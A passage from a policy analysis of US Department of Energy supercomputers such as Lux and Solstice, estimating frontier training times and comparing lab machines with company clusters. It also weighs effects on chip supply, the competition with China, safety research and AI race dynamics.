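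A more realistic use is to produce training data. A quantum computer might calculate the properties of a few hundred molecules that conventional methods get wrong, and an AI model could learn from those results to predict millions of others. Chemists already train models on data from ordinary supercomputers. Quantum data would help only where the existing data are inaccurate, and producing them would require the kind of machine that Quantum Genesis is trying to get built.

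## Effects on the pace of frontier AI

The laboratories' supercomputers are too small to contribute much directly to progress in frontier AI (the most capable current models). Lux would need more than two years to repeat the largest known training run, and one company site has over a hundred times Lux's computing power. Solstice would add much more computing power than Lux if Argonne gets it. The laboratories are more likely to speed up frontier AI indirectly, through new chips, training methods and data, but that effect is hard to measure.

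### How long a frontier training run would take

The length of a training run depends on the number of operations and the speed the machine reaches in practice:

training time = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

A machine's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes 40% for the largest training runs. Tests on Frontier have reached between 22% and 32%, so a fair guess for Lux is 35%, which lies between those results and the 40% assumption.

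Lux has a peak of 20 exaflops in FP8 and would run at about 7 exaflops, or 35% of peak. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 165 days. The Genesis Mission has only half of the machine's time, so it would need 330 days and couldn't use its share for anything else. A finished Solstice, with 100,000 GPUs at 5 petaflops each, would take about a week at the same percentage of peak.

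Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, counts Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest known training run is for Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 took well over 10^27 operations. Developers now rarely publish how much computing they use for training.

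| Training run | All of Lux | Genesis half of Lux | Solstice with Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 165 days | 330 days | 7 days |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 2.3 years | 4.5 years | 33 days |
| 10^27 | 4.5 years | 9 years | 66 days |

The training times for Lux are optimistic because they don't account for failures or for other users needing the machine. Training with 16-bit numbers instead of FP8 would take about twice as long.

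If Solstice gets Nvidia's Rubin chips, as now seems to be the plan, their FP8 speed of about 17.5 petaflops each would cut the week to two days.

### Laboratory machines and company clusters

Epoch AI compares chips in "H100 equivalents", dividing each chip's top 8-bit speed by the roughly 2 petaflops of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, Lux is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s.

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July, and it seems to have done so. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* called it the world's largest AI data centre and put a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the Huawei site 81,000 H100 equivalents, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Anthropic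 and Amazon's New Carlisle campus uses slightly more power than Colossus 2, at 1,037 megawatts against 946.

| Machine or site | H100 equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lux | 10,000 | Running |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | Running |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | Running |
| Solstice with Blackwell GPUs | 250,000 | Planned |
| Solstice with Rubin GPUs | 875,000 | Planned |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | Running |
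| Google DeepMind's Goodnight | 2.0 million | Expected October 2027 |
| Meta's Hyperion | 3.7 million | Expected January 2028 |

At 35% utilisation, Colossus 2 could do 10^26 operations in a day and a half. Lux, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together have the computing power of roughly 100,000 H100s, or 9% of Colossus 2, and they run simulations much of the time.

Companies also use many sites at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. On average, OpenAI added the equivalent of Lux about every three days. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. The estimates are rough (the range for Google DeepMind is 1 to 2.5 million), but Lux is far smaller than any of these totals.

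Delay makes a laboratory machine smaller relative to the largest sites. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so each seven months of delay halves Solstice's relative size. With Rubin chips, Solstice would be close in size to today's largest sites, but if it opened in January 2028, it would have about 24% of the capacity expected for Hyperion. El Capitan was in almost the same position in March 2025, with 22% of the capacity of the largest company machine, and now has about 4%.

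### How companies overtook governments

DOE's machines led the world in AI computing until recently. Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. Oak Ridge's Summit led in 2019, and Frontier led in June 2023. By March 2025 the first Colossus led, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each.

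The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, or doubled every nine months. About half of that growth came from using more chips and half from using better ones. Leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year and leading public ones only 1.9-fold. Companies' share of the total rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. (The rest had mixed ownership.)

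According to Epoch AI, total computing power grows 2.7-fold a year for companies and 1.8-fold for the public sector. At those rates, the ratio of company to public computing rises by half every year. DOE would have to nearly triple its AI computing annually to match companies' growth.

The data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues think they found government machines more easily because governments are more open about them. The true public share is therefore probably even lower. Lux and Solstice may not count as public, because the dataset has a separate category for machines with both public and private owners.

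Ownership of AI computing power has since become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and a government could do the same.

### What the laboratories have trained themselves

Laboratory staff and their partners have trained several language models on Frontier and Aurora, all of them small. The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the machine does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

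In 2023 a team at Oak Ridge worked out how to train a model with a trillion parameters on Frontier. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) puts the memory needed at 24 terabytes, the full memory of nearly 190 of Frontier's GPUs. The team adapted existing software to split the model between GPUs and searched for the most efficient way to do so. Training ran at 188 petaflops on about 1,500 GPUs, which is 32% of their peak speed.

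This was a speed test. At 188 petaflops, training the model would take a year on one trillion tokens and 30 years on 30 trillion, the size of the largest dataset the team mentioned. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports a bigger test of a 320-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 of Frontier's GPUs. It reached 1.38 exaflops, which was only 22% of peak. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take 2.3 years.

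Argonne has gone further with AuroraGPT, a series of models meant to become a scientific assistant. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes it as an internally funded project to build a large model that can reason about science and generate new insights. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* lists it as an INCITE project and shows a training run for a 7-billion-parameter version on 2 trillion tokens. A later presentation, *AuroraGPT*, reports that two training runs of a 2-billion-parameter version stayed stable through 7 trillion tokens. Training each of these models took about 8 × 10^22 operations, which is about a quarter of what GPT-3 needed in 2020 and one six-thousandth of Grok 4's total.

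The Intel team that trained the Mula models on Aurora explains in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) that training takes at least 16 bytes of memory per parameter. This includes 2 bytes for the parameter, 2 for its latest correction, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for running averages. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 gigabytes. Each Aurora GPU consists of two halves with 64 gigabytes each, so even this small model doesn't fit on one half and the software has to split it.

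The largest Mula model has 220 billion parameters and needs at least 3.5 terabytes of memory. It is a mixture of experts, a model with many small sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. Each expert layer has 240 experts and uses eight for each token, so only about 10 billion parameters are active. The team divided the layers between eight nodes, and the experts in each layer between the 12 GPU halves in a node. Sending every token to all 12 halves was faster than sending each one only where it was needed, because Intel's communication software handles regular traffic much better.

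| Model | Machine | Parameters | Training data | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge test, 2023 | Frontier | 1 trillion | Speed test only | – |
| *Democratizing AI* test, 2025 | Frontier | 320 billion | Speed test only | – |
| AuroraGPT-7B | Aurora | 7 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 8 × 10^22 |
| AuroraGPT-2B | Aurora | 2 billion | 7 trillion tokens | 8 × 10^22 |
| Mula-7B | Aurora | 7 billion, 1.3 billion active | 4 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^22 |
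| Mula-220B | Aurora | 220 billion, 10 billion active | 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10^21 |

Mula-7B scored 47.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. OLMoE, an open model of the same design trained on 1.3 passes through the same data instead of one, scored 50.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 86% in 2023. The Intel team stopped training its largest model early because it only wanted to show that training at that size worked. Efficiency fell by only 10% when the team went from 384 GPU halves to 12,288, about a tenth of Aurora.

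None of these models came close to the frontier. DOE doesn't appear to have announced a Genesis Mission model that took close to 10^26 operations to train. For general work, the laboratories largely rely on models developed elsewhere.

The hardware wasn't always the obstacle to training frontier models. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. Frontier was already running when OpenAI released GPT-4, and could have done that many in about ten weeks, even at 22% utilisation. Aurora also has a higher theoretical peak speed for training than Lux. *AERIS* (2025), which describes a weather and climate model trained on Aurora, lists a 16-bit peak of 458 teraflops per GPU. That makes 29 exaflops for the whole machine, enough for 10^26 operations in about 113 days at 35% utilisation.

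But 113 days is nearly a third of a year. To train one such model, Argonne would have to take about half the time that INCITE normally gives out and turn away dozens of other projects. It would also need a team to collect the data, run many smaller experiments before the big run, and teach the finished model to follow instructions, work for which companies have thousands of people.

### How laboratory spending could speed up frontier AI

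Supercomputers at the national laboratories could speed up frontier AI most obviously by giving developers more computing power. Paying partners can buy time on Lux, and a frontier developer could be one of them. But the paid half of Lux equals only 5,000 H100s, about 0.3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Half of Solstice would be more useful, at 125,000 H100 equivalents with Blackwell chips, or 7% of OpenAI's total.

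DOE's orders could also encourage chip makers to invest, as they did in the early years of GPU computing. IFP credits DOE and Nvidia with introducing GPUs to supercomputers, which AI companies later built on. Today the effect on Nvidia must be small. Pilz and colleagues cite public estimates that Nvidia shipped about 2 million H100s in 2024, so the number of GPUs for Solstice would equal 5% of one year's shipments of a single older product.

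DOE probably matters more to AMD. If AMD's testing on Lux makes its chips more reliable, all its large customers benefit, including OpenAI. A stronger AMD would also put pressure on Nvidia's prices. These effects could speed up frontier AI more than the work done on Lux.

Engineering knowledge has mostly moved from companies to laboratories. For its trillion-parameter test, Oak Ridge adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed, software from Nvidia and Microsoft. Companies could also use some of the laboratories' improvements. For example, the Intel team's code for mixtures of experts made training up to 1.7 times as fast on Aurora, but the team wrote it for Intel's GPUs, which frontier developers hardly use.

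Among the national laboratories' contributions to AI, scientific data has the best record. Brookhaven National Laboratory started a collection of protein structures in 1971 that became the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on it, and AlphaFold's developers won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. That success came about 50 years after the collection began, and AlphaFold is a specialised model that predicts protein structures. New data from the Genesis Mission would probably make specialised models much better and general ones a little better at science.

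Research on chips and algorithms could have the largest effect, because a single advance can improve every machine. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates were using about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A training method that saved 1% of that computing power would free the equivalent of 60,000 H100s, or six times the capacity of Lux. The Genesis Mission's challenges include microelectronics and better data centres, and AI could help laboratories search for new chip materials or designs.

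This route is slow and uncertain. A new material can take a decade to reach a chip factory. Better algorithms spread faster, but companies have far more people looking for them and far more computing power to test them on. If DOE's researchers publish what they find, Chinese developers can use it too.

The laboratories also train people. A graduate student who has kept a computing job running on thousands of GPUs has a rare skill, and AI companies can pay much more for it than DOE can. When someone with this skill leaves for a company, the company's work speeds up slightly and the laboratory's slows down.

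Federal land is DOE's largest contribution to frontier AI by power capacity. The private campus at Paducah would have 1.8 gigawatts by 2031, nearly twice what New Carlisle has now. But the campus does not depend on the laboratories' supercomputers, and its developers might have built elsewhere if DOE had not offered the site.

### Scarce chips and work that would have happened anyway

The size of these effects depends on what would have happened without DOE. Chip factories can't expand quickly, so in the short run every GPU that goes to Argonne is one that another customer doesn't get. Solstice would then change who uses the world's AI computing without adding to the supply.

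Solstice could even slow frontier developers slightly. Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers together probably use under half of the world's AI computing power. If the chips for Solstice would otherwise have been divided in the same proportions, those developers would have received nearly half of them. They would lose somewhat more than 100,000 H100 equivalents, or about 2% of what they had at the end of 2025. They could recover some of this by using their share of Solstice. Over several years, DOE's orders might also persuade chip makers to build more capacity, which would shrink the loss.

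Lux displaced much less. Epoch AI estimated that chip makers had delivered roughly 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide by late 2025, and Lux's 10,000 are less than 0.1% of that total.

Much of the engineering would also have happened anyway. AMD has to test its chips on large clusters whether or not Oak Ridge has one, and it could have rented a building to house its own. OpenAI and Anthropic would be improving their models' science skills even without a memorandum from DOE. The laboratories add only what these companies couldn't have got elsewhere, such as specialists who can check a model's answers. There is little sign that a shortage of such people is holding frontier AI back.

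### Does competition with China require it?

In the Department of Energy's announcement of Solstice, Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented the machine as part of "winning the AI race". A Chinese machine, LineShine, has led the TOP500 list since June 2026, which makes it easy to persuade people of this argument.

The best version of this argument is that the government needs AI computing it controls, not that it needs to match companies' computing power. Weapons laboratories can't send secrets to a commercial cloud, and the dispute with Anthropic showed that the government and a supplier can fall out within weeks. Companies also have little reason to use scarce GPUs for nuclear clean-up or fusion. If China's government directs its AI industry towards such goals and the US leaves them to the market, the US could fall behind in science and defence even if it has the best chatbots.

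This is a good case for laboratory machines in general, but it doesn't show that the US needs them to keep its lead in frontier AI, because American companies already have a large advantage in computing. Pilz and colleagues found that the US had about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in their data in March 2025, and China had 15%. Huawei's Horinger site has eight times the capacity of Lux, but it is much smaller than the leading American sites.

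China's chip shortage should also last for some years. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Export policy therefore matters far more to the race with China than DOE's purchases. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the sale would provide as much computing power as 12 Solstice supercomputers with Blackwell chips.

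### Is it too small to matter?

Spending figures support this view for the machines that are running. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. DOE has requested $1.2 billion for its new AI and quantum office, which Congress hasn't granted and which would pay for about nine days of OpenAI's computing. IFP concludes that DOE should consider coordinating and reducing risks for others instead of trying to lead in computing.

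The spending could still matter despite these numbers. The first GPU supercomputers were also small by today's standards, and the Protein Data Bank cost very little compared with what people have done with it. These successes are a reason to fund a variety of research, but they are weak evidence that a particular machine will change the frontier, because successes are easy to pick out in hindsight and DOE has funded many projects that had no effect on AI.

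Solstice is the main exception. It is due to open in 2027 with Rubin chips, and would be big enough to train a model in a few weeks that is at or near the frontier of late 2026. DOE would still need the staff, the data and the willingness to give one project most of the machine.

### Public computing for safety research and oversight

Pilz and colleagues worry that academic researchers, who have often tested AI independently, are losing access to large machines. They cite a study that found academic institutions' share of large-scale models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Most universities cannot afford to rent more than a few thousand chips, even for a short time. Governments are also becoming less aware of what companies can do, because companies publish less about their research than public laboratories used to.

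A public machine could help with the first problem, and it wouldn't have to be as big as Colossus 2. The Genesis half of Lux could do all the training operations for a model like AuroraGPT-7B in about seven hours. In a month, a team could train a hundred versions of the model, each with different material removed from the training data, and test which still had dangerous knowledge. Few universities could pay for that, and a company might not publish an embarrassing result.

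Small models are of limited use for this work because some behaviour, such as recognising that they are being tested, may appear only in much more capable models. To study such behaviour, outsiders need access to a company's model more than they need GPUs. DOE already gets this access for testing models on nuclear topics, without using Lux.

Computing time also helps only if it goes to safety research, and outsiders can't tell whether safety projects get any of the Genesis Mission's half of Lux. To address the government's loss of visibility into frontier AI, Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report the size and performance of their machines. This would cost very little compared with building Solstice, and the government would learn more about the frontier.

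### Does it fuel a dangerous race?

People who fear an AI race can object to Lux even if they accept that it is tiny. Developers cut corners on safety when they think a rival is about to overtake them. If the US government says that it is in a race and must win, companies have a better excuse to hurry, and officials have a reason not to slow them down. China's leaders may respond to that statement, and to the involvement of nuclear weapons laboratories, even though Lux adds little computing power.

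The partnerships could make DOE reluctant to support rules that would delay its partners' products. If the laboratories succeed in using AI to design better chips and algorithms, they would speed up the kind of progress that safety researchers find hardest to keep up with.

The political side of this argument is stronger than the computing side. Companies were racing one another long before DOE announced Lux, and they have far more money at stake than DOE can offer. China must also have begun LineShine years before the Genesis Mission existed, because the machine uses its own custom processor. DOE's machines probably didn't start the race between companies or the one with China, but they could make either harder to stop, since a government that has called AI a race would find it awkward to propose a joint slowdown.

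DOE could reduce this risk without giving up the machines. It could drop the language of winning, keep companies from using its computers for frontier training runs, and reserve part of Lux for safety work. The first would cost nothing. The second would be hard to combine with Solstice, because the companies paying for that machine will expect to use it.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreements

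Most of these disputes are about facts that somebody already knows or could collect.

| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Do the machines speed up frontier developers directly? | Names of Lux's paying partners and the type of work they run; the companies' share of Solstice |
| Do they add to the supply of chips? | Whether AMD and Nvidia ordered more production for DOE or took chips from other customers |
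| Do the laboratories' ideas spread? | Chip features and training code that companies adopted, with dates to show who had them first |
| Does competition with China require them? | Government work that couldn't run on rented or company-owned computers |
| Do they help safety? | Node-hours spent on safety research, and findings that made a developer change a model |
| Do they make the race worse? | Chinese plans that respond to DOE's machines; companies that shortened safety testing because of government pressure |

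DOE could answer several of these questions with little effort. Oak Ridge and Argonne already publish the title and node-hours of every INCITE award, so DOE could do the same for the Genesis half of Lux. It could also state whether any frontier developer uses the paid half, without revealing what the developer runs there.

The effect on China will be much harder to establish, because its government rarely publishes the reasons for its computing projects. Even if an official cited the Genesis Mission, they might only be using it to win funding for a machine that China had already planned.
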